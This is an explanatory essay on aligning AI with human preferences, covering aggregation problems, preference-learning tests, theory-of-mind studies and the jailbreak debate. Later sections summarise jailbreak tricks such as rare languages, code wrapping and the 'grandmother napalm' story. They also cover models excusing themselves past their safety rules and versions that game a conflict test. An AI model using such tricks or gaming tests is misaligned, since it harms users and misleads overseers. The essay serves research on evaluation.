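The drawback is that people would have to live by their old values, as they would under Carroll and colleagues' initial reward. Hibbard asks whether anyone would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. His agent therefore relearns people's values at intervals, perhaps at every step. Its design requires this, whether or not the change is good by its current values. If the coffee drinker gives up caffeine, the assistant will adjust to this at the next update.

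These updates weaken the protection, because the agent also learns any change in values that it has caused, even by accident. With frequent updates it learns such changes sooner, but with rare ones it keeps serving wishes that people have given up. Carroll and colleagues add that relearning may not free someone whose preferences an AI has already fixed in place, since that person may ask to stay as they are. Hibbard acknowledges that exploring a future is also different from living in it. A preview of his unhappy life as a poet would not necessarily save Derek from it, because he wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy.

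### Adding up different people

Da Costa and colleagues extend their version of Asimov's First Law to n people by giving the agent a preferred distribution over everybody's harm. Their simplest suggestion treats people equally and independently:

$$P(\text{harm}_1, \ldots, \text{harm}_n \mid d) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{harm}_i \mid d)$$

The agent's penalty for harm depends on the logarithm of this product, which is a sum with one term for each person. If the preferred probability falls exponentially as harm rises, the penalty is proportional to total harm. Three nats of harm to one person then count the same as one nat to each of three people. If the probability fell exponentially with the *square* of harm, the harm to one person would count three times as much (9 compared with 3). Designers therefore take a position on fairness when they choose how the probability falls with harm. Da Costa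 and colleagues call the choice of joint distribution a complex ethical and societal question and leave it open.

Any such sum also assumes that a nat of harm means the same for everyone. Harm here is how surprising an experience is under the person's own world model. Suppose one colleague's model has eight equally likely kinds of morning and another's has only two. Every morning then has a surprise of ln 8 (2.08 nats) for the first and ln 2 (0.69 nats) for the second. By this measure the first is harmed three times as much, though neither is worse off. An assistant that gave priority to the person with the most harm would always help the colleague who makes finer distinctions.

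Designers could subtract each person's usual surprise, which would bring both colleagues to zero but would not make the sizes of their disappointments comparable. Suppose there is one cup of coffee left. A manager who has always had coffee expects to get it with probability 0.999, and a new colleague with probability 0.9. Going without counts as 6.9 nats of harm for the manager and 2.3 for the colleague, so the assistant serves the manager, because the rule favours whoever is most used to getting their way.

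Keeping ratings between 0 and 1 limits how much any one person can affect the average. Hibbard compares this to "one person, one vote" and says that averaging also evens out inconsistencies in individual ratings. Someone who rates every future 0 does not change how the futures rank. But averaging treats the range from 0 to 1 as meaning the same to everyone, so one person's mild preference for dark roast could count as much as another person's allergy.

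Hibbard considers two other ways to combine ratings. The first follows the political philosopher John Rawls and maximises the lowest rating. This assumes that ratings can be compared between people, and if nothing could please one person, the agent would have no way to improve its score. Hibbard prefers the second, which puts each rating through a curve that rises more and more slowly and then takes the average, so that improvements for dissatisfied people count for more. The invented example below uses a square root for the curve, and its third person is the colleague who hates the smell.

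| Plan for the kitchen | Three people's ratings | Average | Lowest | Average of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong coffee every day | 1, 0.9, 0.1 | **0.67** | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| Strong coffee on alternate days | 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.4 | **0.79** |
| Weak coffee every day | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | **0.5** | 0.71 |

Each method picks a different plan from the same ratings. Knowing more about the three people would not show which plan to choose, because the methods differ in how much they let a gain for one person make up for a loss to another.

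Designers could avoid comparing the strength of people's preferences by using only rankings, but rankings may not produce a winner. Suppose one colleague ranks tea above coffee above water, another ranks coffee above water above tea, and a third ranks water above tea above coffee. A majority prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea, so the group has no best drink even though each colleague's preferences are sensible.

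People may also exaggerate. If the colleague who hates the smell rated strong coffee every day at 0 and alternate days at 1, the option with the highest average would change to alternate days. Hibbard's agent gets ratings from its models of people instead of from the people, but an accurate model of somebody who exaggerates will produce exaggerated ratings too.

Somebody also has to decide whose preferences count. Hibbard would have parents or guardians answer for young children, and he suggests that the current members of D could decide by consensus whether to admit new kinds of beings. He concedes that his design relies on the collective judgement of humanity, and that this is risky. The curve gives minorities some protection, but the designers choose how much.

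### Getting along without a model of anyone

Da Costa and colleagues describe another way for agents to be aligned, which doesn't require them to understand one another. Gut bacteria are mostly aligned with the person they live in, though they presumably don't know what that person believes or wants. An assistant that refilled whichever jar was emptiest could similarly serve tea drinkers and coffee drinkers without a model of either.

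David Hyland and colleagues introduced the formal idea, the *free-energy equilibrium*, in 2024. It generalises the *Nash equilibrium* of game theory, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The new version covers agents with limited powers of reasoning, and judges how well each agent does by how well its experience fits its world model instead of by its winnings. Da Costa and colleagues ask which kinds of interaction give every member of a group the greatest well-being, measured by this fit. Engineers might then build agents that move the whole group closer to such an equilibrium. This approach could suit large groups, or groups whose members differ greatly in ability.

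An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium between selfish players, and a generalisation of Nash equilibrium probably has the same weakness. An office where everyone has given up on the broken coffee machine could be in equilibrium, because everybody's predictions come true.

According to Da Costa and colleagues, simulations suggest that populations may reach such equilibria naturally, perhaps over evolutionary timescales, once all the agents have the same world model and preferences. They note that nobody has extended these simulations to agents that model one another or learn their own preferences. If people and an AI system did converge on shared preferences, the people might have done most of the changing, and we could not tell from the free-energy equilibrium alone whether they or the AI had adapted.

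### Whether preferences are the right target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that these difficulties come from treating preferences as the foundation of alignment. It criticises four assumptions that often go together: people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, rational agents maximise expected utility, aligning an AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences.

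They argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons when they have to choose, so preferences are not basic. Those values may be *incommensurable*, meaning that no common scale can measure them. Suppose the coffee drinker can't decide between keeping Ruth's old pot, out of loyalty, and buying a better machine. If the two options were exactly equal in value, adding a free bag of beans to the machine would settle the choice. If the coffee drinker still can't decide with the beans included, their preferences are incomplete. No single utility function can represent incomplete preferences, so an assistant that fitted one anyway would be making the decision for them.

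Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that rationality requires ranking everything. They propose tool-like AI systems whose preferences are coherent only within a limited task. Expected utility theory cannot rule out any preference as unacceptable, since someone who enjoys humiliating a colleague can have preferences as consistent as anyone else's.

Their alternative is to align each AI system with standards that suit its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would aim to be a *good assistant*. In the office, people might agree that the assistant must share supplies fairly, be honest about what is broken, and not change anyone's tastes without their knowledge. These standards would rule out secretly sweetening the coffee, and nobody would first have to decide whether the person's present or future taste has more authority. The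 assistant could still offer the sour light roast openly.

In his book, Hibbard argues against relying on such standards. He thinks that rules written by people are always ambiguous, that somebody has to interpret them case by case, and that the interpreters may be unfair or unable to keep up. Negotiation also brings back part of the aggregation problem, because the colleague who hates the smell and the one who loves strong coffee may want different rules. Still, people with very different tastes can often agree on what an assistant must not do, and they need to agree only about the assistant's role, not about the best future for everyone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a broad research agenda, not a decisive case for any one claim.

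Later work partly supports their diagnosis. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. They also worry that developers are increasingly replacing human judges with language models, which could leave people fewer ways to dispute the values built into AI systems. But their survey probably exaggerates how dominant preferences are, because they chose from papers published between 2016 and 2024 that cited four well-known works, all about training on human preferences or feedback.

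Two other recent proposals, de Font-Reaulx's network of values and the method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues for learning named values, keep some of the reasons behind people's preferences. Neither resolves the complaint about incommensurable values, since both still add everything up on one scale.

Learning a model of people does not require making their preferences the AI's final goal. Even a role-based assistant has to know that one colleague likes strong coffee and another hates the smell in order to treat them fairly. It would use that knowledge to do its job within the agreed standards, and would leave the decision about Ruth's pot to the person who uses the pot.

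## Testing whether a system knows human preferences and acts on them

An assistant with agreed standards for its role still has to know what the people around it want and act on it. Designers can check this with three tests. In a *prediction test*, the assistant predicts choices it has not seen, such as what a coffee drinker will have next week. In an *editing test*, researchers find the part of the assistant that represents the person's preference, change it, and check whether the assistant's behaviour changes to match. In a *conflict test*, they give the assistant a reason to ignore the preference, such as a bonus for using up old tea bags, and see whether it still brings coffee.

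A con artist would pass the prediction test but fail the conflict test. An assistant that brought everyone coffee regardless of their preferences might pass the conflict test in this kitchen but fail the other two tests.

Language models are the largest available case for such tests. Developers first train these neural networks to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of mostly human writing. Predicting this text well should require some model of people. Developers then train the networks further, partly with reinforcement learning, to respond in ways people prefer.

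Unlike the agents in the earlier designs, which had a utility function or preferred distribution that their designers could point to, a language model has no separate part that holds its goals. It also may not have learned a causal model of people. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) notes that language models may change their behaviour for arbitrary reasons, such as an irrelevant detail in the prompt. He found the evidence on their agency and theory of mind surprisingly inconclusive.

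### Predicting what people choose

The most ambitious prediction test so far used Centaur, a language model that Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They collected the records of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices, and wrote them out in ordinary English. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an existing language model, to predict what each person did. Training left the original network unchanged and adjusted only small added components, equal to 0.15% of its size.

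Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They scored it by

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(\text{the choice the person made at step } t)$$

Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 0. The table also includes scores for Llama without the extra training and for models that psychologists built for particular experiments.

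| What was new in the test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The structure (three slot machines instead of two) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The subject (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

In the first row, Centaur gave a typical choice a probability of e^−0.44, or 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models. It beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. The result in the last row is less impressive. The questions came from a law school admission test, which usually offers five answers, and treating five answers as equally likely would score ln 5, or 1.61.

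Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play economic games that required it to predict another player's moves. It was right 64% of the time when the other player was human and 35% when it was an artificial player with matching statistics. Human participants had shown the same pattern. The 2024 preprint *Centaur* also reports that the model worked on experiments on moral decisions that were not in its training data, and that its uncertainty helped to predict how long people took to answer.

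These results are strong evidence that a language model can learn how people behave in a laboratory. They are weaker evidence that it can learn their preferences, because many of the experiments gave participants a goal. In a typical slot-machine task, participants were told to win as many points as possible, and Centaur had to predict how well they would do. An assistant has to do the opposite and infer people's goals from what they do. The participants were also mostly from Western, educated and rich societies, and the data include little that would help a model distinguish between individuals.

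Several critics doubt that Centaur predicts choices for the right reasons. Suppose the coffee drinker has coffee for 50 mornings, the machine breaks for good, and they have tea for the next 50. The rule "same as yesterday" gets 98 of 99 predictions right. But if the rule starts from the first morning and uses its own predictions in place of the person's actual choices, it will predict coffee forever, because it contains no information about the machine or the person.

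*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) ran Centaur on its own in this way. In one task, the better of two slot machines paid out 80% of the time, and after 50 rounds the machines swapped odds. People notice this and switch after several rounds. Centaur switched only weakly on average, and in some runs it never switched, although it had predicted individual choices in this task better than Llama did. In a card-sorting task outside its training data, where the rule changes without warning, it made many more mistakes than people do.

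Binz and colleagues had done a similar check, with a more favorable result. In a task about when to explore unfamiliar options, Centaur won an average of 54.1 points, close to people's 52.8. Namazova and colleagues used the same task and found that Centaur did not explore more when it had more rounds left, as people do. Two players can win the same amount in different ways, so matching how people explore is a more demanding test than matching their winnings. Namazova and colleagues also note that the comparison with psychologists' models put those models at a disadvantage, because researchers usually fit them to each individual.

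Another criticism is that Centaur relies heavily on patterns in a person's earlier answers. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that the model still beat the psychologists' models without a description of the task, but did worse than them in other tasks when it could not see the earlier choices. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested Centaur on the four tasks it predicted best, with the instructions removed or replaced by an order always to answer "J". Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four. When everything except the choices was removed, it beat them on two.

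The false instruction is weaker evidence than it seems. Centaur is meant to predict which key a person pressed, and the record it was given showed that the person did not always press J, so it made sense to ignore the instruction. Centaur also predicted best with the true instructions, so it was using them. An outside commentator in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* judged that the criticism shifts the burden of proof but does not refute the wider programme, which seems right.

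Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that Centaur leads towards a model of behaviour with no account of the thinking behind it. Whether or not this matters for psychology, it matters a great deal for alignment, because even a perfect Centaur would give an assistant only the person's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a policy does not determine what the person wants. A system that passes the prediction test has the evidence from which to infer preferences, but it may not have inferred them.

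### Beliefs and wishes in stories

Psychologists test theory of mind more directly with *false-belief* stories. In one, somebody puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and somebody else moves it to another cupboard. A child or a machine then has to say where the first person will look, which requires separating what that person believes from what is true. According to the survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many newly written stories of this kind as six-year-olds do.

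The same survey reports that in 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to a test story could make the models of the time fail. In one story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it holds chocolate. If the bag is transparent, the person can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often still answered that the person believed it held chocolate.

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, repeated this with newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They wrote new stories on Ullman's principles, in case the models had seen the originals in training. The models were almost perfect on the classic tests. The table gives the share of available marks on 14 questions about the altered stories. Four of these questions, based on two kinds of alteration, were far harder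 for the models than the rest.

| Model | Ten questions | The four hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100% | 0% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 70% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 25% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% |
| Grok 3 mini | 90% | 0% |

In one of the hardest stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves. Lin moves it to a suitcase, and Adu comes back. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. But anyone picturing the room would expect him to see the flower as he walked in. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because these alterations are obvious only to someone who can picture the scene. If so, the models misunderstand physical scenes more than they misunderstand minds, but an assistant would mispredict the person's behavior either way. For example, it might expect the coffee drinker to press the button on a broken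 machine despite a large notice on the front.

Models sometimes seem to fail even when they have the knowledge they need. In another story, Jake packs toys into a shoe box, closes it, writes a label and then reads the words "nike shoes" on it. Claude, answering without reasoning, said Jake would believe that the box held shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer and pointed out that he had packed the box himself. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new kind of understanding. Their test had only a few stories of each type.

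Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, judges models by how they behave rather than by what they say about a story. Models released before mid-2025 failed all of his tasks, but more recent ones modelled what others know as well as people did, so older failures are a poor guide to current systems. However, *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) warns that structured tasks may make models' social reasoning look more robust than it is.

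Most of these tests concern beliefs. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) also tested wishes, and the results were much worse. In the first setting, a character can open a box beside him or walk 50 steps to a basket, and each holds apples, oranges or both. The researchers tried all 243 combinations of what he likes, what he believes and what is really there. GPT-4o's predictions matched a model of sensible human planning better than they matched simpler rules, though the box was the right answer 85% of the time.

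They then moved the story to a film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and action and romance replace apples and oranges. Every situation in the first setting has an exact counterpart in the second. If GPT-4o had a general idea of how beliefs and wishes lead to actions, its answers in one setting should predict its answers in the other.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two settings |
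|---|---|
| What the character believes | 0.78 |
| What the character will do | 0.48 |
| What he believes and likes, together | 0.39 |
| What he likes | 0.18 |

A correlation of 0.18 means that the answers about likes in one setting account for about 3% of the variation in the other. This row is the most important one for the proposal to learn people's preferences.

Muchovej and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o's answers within a single setting were consistent with each other. Suppose a model is told that someone walked to the kettle, and it infers that they love coffee and think the coffee machine works. Given a person with that preference and belief, the model should then predict that they will walk to the kettle. If it predicts that they will walk to the machine, the preference and belief it inferred don't explain the walk to the kettle. A model can pass this check without thinking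 as people do, but GPT-4o often failed it.

The team ran these tests in November 2024 on one model and expected other models to perform similarly. Ackerman's results give some reason to doubt this for newer models, at least with regard to knowledge. The two settings may also be less alike than the researchers intended, since waiting 85 minutes for a better film is not obviously the same sort of inconvenience as walking 50 steps. But that would not explain why the answers were inconsistent within one setting. Repeating the experiment on current models would cost little and be more informative than another set of false-belief stories.

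### Finding a preference and changing it

A model can give the right answers without having anything inside it that stands for the person's preference. To look inside, researchers often use a *linear probe*. They record the network's internal activity as a list of numbers h while it reads many stories, and find weights w and a constant b so that

$$w \cdot h + b$$

is positive when, say, the character believes the chocolate is in the blue cupboard, and negative otherwise. If the probe works on new stories, the information is there in a simple form. The network might still not use it. To find out, researchers *steer* the network by replacing h with h + αw, where α sets the size of the push, and see whether its answers change.

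The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study that probed and steered two small models. Separate probes could read off what the character in a false-belief story believed and what was actually true, so the models represented the two separately. Steering along the probes' directions changed how well the models did on theory-of-mind tasks, including tasks the probes had not been trained on. The representations were better in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

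Small language models partly pass the editing test for beliefs about where things are. Preferences are harder to test. A story states where the chocolate is, so researchers know what the probe should find, but people's values differ in strength, depend on the alternatives and often appear nowhere in the text. So a good result on beliefs does not show whether language models contain the simple embedding of human values that *Alignment By Default* predicts. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity matched recordings of human brain activity better than Llama's did, but this general resemblance does not show which part of Centaur's activity represents what a person wants.

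In the kitchen example, researchers would have to show that they had changed the preference and not something else. The coffee lover from the earlier calculation makes tea 12% of the time when they know the coffee machine works. The assistant predicts what this person will do in the office and in a café that serves both drinks.

| What the researchers change in the assistant's model | Chance of tea in the office | Chance of tea in the café |
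|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | 12% |
| The person now prefers tea | 88% | 88% |
| The person now thinks the office machine is broken | 88% | 12% |

Researchers who looked only at the office could not tell the last two rows apart. They would also need to check a second colleague who loves coffee. If the assistant now predicts that this colleague will drink tea too, the edit may only have made it predict tea more often. After a successful edit, the assistant should also order more tea bags for the first person. If its forecasts change but its orders do not, the researchers have found what it knows about the person, but its actions depend on something else.

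### When the task points the other way

Besides producing a pass or a fail, the conflict test can estimate the other-regarding weight λ, which designers cannot set directly in a language model. The person in the kitchen values coffee 0.4 more than tea. Suppose the designers offer the assistant a bonus, on the same scale, for each tea bag it uses, and raise the bonus until it brings tea. If the assistant switches to tea once the bonus passes 0.4, it gives the person's satisfaction the same weight as its own reward. If it switches at 0.1, it gives their satisfaction a quarter of that weight.

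Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for observing what it does. Ackerman found that even the most advanced models failed his test of modelling themselves unless they could write out their reasoning first. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) notes growing evidence that models can sometimes recognise and describe their own patterns of behaviour, but a safety test needs them to do so reliably. A model that had learned to give reassuring answers would also give one when asked about its own behaviour.

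The same paper reviews work on *emergent misalignment*, in which extra training on a seemingly harmless task gives an otherwise well-behaved model broad harmful tendencies. The extra training probably changes what the model does with its knowledge of what people want. It seems unlikely to erase that knowledge, since the model learned it from an enormous amount of text.

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) found something similar in models that had received further training on mathematics or programming. When reasoning about a harmful request after this training, the models sometimes justified ignoring their own safety rules, for example by assuming without evidence that the user had an innocent purpose. They had not been trained to do this. A model that makes an excuse has presumably recognized that the request needs one, so it knew enough to refuse but helped anyway. The model that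 Williams and colleagues trained on thumbs-up ratings made similar excuses.

Both results suggest that a system's concern for what people want can weaken as a side effect of training it to be good at something else. Developers therefore need to repeat the conflict test after every round of training, including rounds unrelated to values.

### The argument over jailbreaks

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a post from February 2026, uses the long history of jailbreaks to test the hope that capable learners will pick up human values on their own.

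The post argues that if models absorb values from human text, "don't help people do obvious serious harm" should be one of the first they learn. The rule is simple, human writing is full of it, developers reinforce it heavily, and companies lose money and reputation when models break it. Yet for years users have got round it by translating a request into a rare language, putting it in the past tense or hiding it in computer code. None of these changes would confuse a person who cared about the rule. The post concludes that training taught the models narrow habits of refusing in familiar cases, rather than the rule itself.

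One reply is that a language model is not a single agent. It can imitate many characters, and some jailbreaks work by replacing the helpful assistant with a character that has no scruples. On this view, individual characters can be aligned or misaligned, but it makes little sense to ask whether the model as a whole is aligned. Andreoletti, defending the post, answers that people need the whole system to be safe. Developers would have to make the assistant character both good and hard to dislodge, and jailbreaks show that it can still be dislodged. The commenter who raised the point largely agreed, and mentioned recent research on keeping models in their usual character.

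The same commenter argued that other jailbreaks work by deceiving the model. In a well-known example, the user claims that their late grandmother used to sing them to sleep with the recipe for napalm, and asks to hear it again. If the story were true, answering might be kind and do little harm, since the user would already know the recipe. On this view, the model is wrong to believe the story, but its moral judgement is reasonable given that belief. The commenter took the success of such stories as evidence for learned values, because a moral excuse could not work on a system with no morals. Another reader replied that many jailbreaks are near-gibberish, which cannot work by giving the model a false belief.

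Suppose the office assistant has to keep a colleague's home address private. If a stranger claims to be the colleague's doctor and says there is an emergency, the assistant may hand over the address because it thinks the colleague would want that. If the stranger instead gets the address by putting the request inside computer code, the colleague's wishes haven't changed. The designers could then ask the assistant, in the same conversation, whether the colleague would object. If it says no, the odd format has disrupted its knowledge of the colleague's wishes, but if it says yes, it gave out the address despite knowing the colleague would object. The February post says that models apparently know better even while jailbroken. Its conclusion depends on this claim, but it gives no measurements to support it.

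Others deny that jailbreaks are evidence about a model's values. *Stop posting prompt injections on Twitter* calls them misuse by clever users, and points out that con artists and politicians also get people to act against their values. A comment on *Eliciting bad contexts* adds that enough searching can find an input that makes any language model produce almost any output. By its estimate, controlling the input at a single position can dictate about 124 pieces of output half the time. No system could meet a standard that forbids bad output on every possible input.

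That is a good argument against demanding perfection, but a weaker one against the February post, whose examples are simple tricks that didn't take a huge search to find. It also leaves out the possibility that both sides are describing the same model. Suppose a model does what people mean in 99.5% of cases, even when somebody is trying to trick it. Almost everyone who uses it will find it well behaved, but somebody who makes 1,000 independent attempts to trick it has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once.

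With a chatbot, an attacker looks for gaps in the model's learned restraint. An agent with a difficult task can find those gaps itself while searching for a way to finish, as it can with a guardrail. The everyday good behaviour of language models is evidence for the approach, because it shows that training on human text and feedback gives them a usable understanding of what people mean. It is much weaker evidence that a system will still act on that understanding when it is searching hard for a way round it.

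### When developers train against the tests

As with Cannell's simboxes, developers who keep the systems that score well may end up with some that only appear to care. Suppose they produce 100 versions of the kitchen assistant. Ten care about the person and always pass the conflict test. The other 90 don't care about the person, but nine of them pass because they have learned to treat any offer of a bonus for tea bags as a trap. Nine of the 19 versions that pass are therefore bad, and running the same test again will not remove them. A new test that catches 90% of bad versions, whether or not they pass the first test, would leave about one bad version among 11.

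A Redwood Research blog post written with Westover and Khandelwal makes the general point that selecting models too hard on a fixed set of measures makes them drift in ways those measures don't detect. Developers who run all three tests should therefore keep some versions of each test that they never use to train or choose a system, and replace any they end up using that way.
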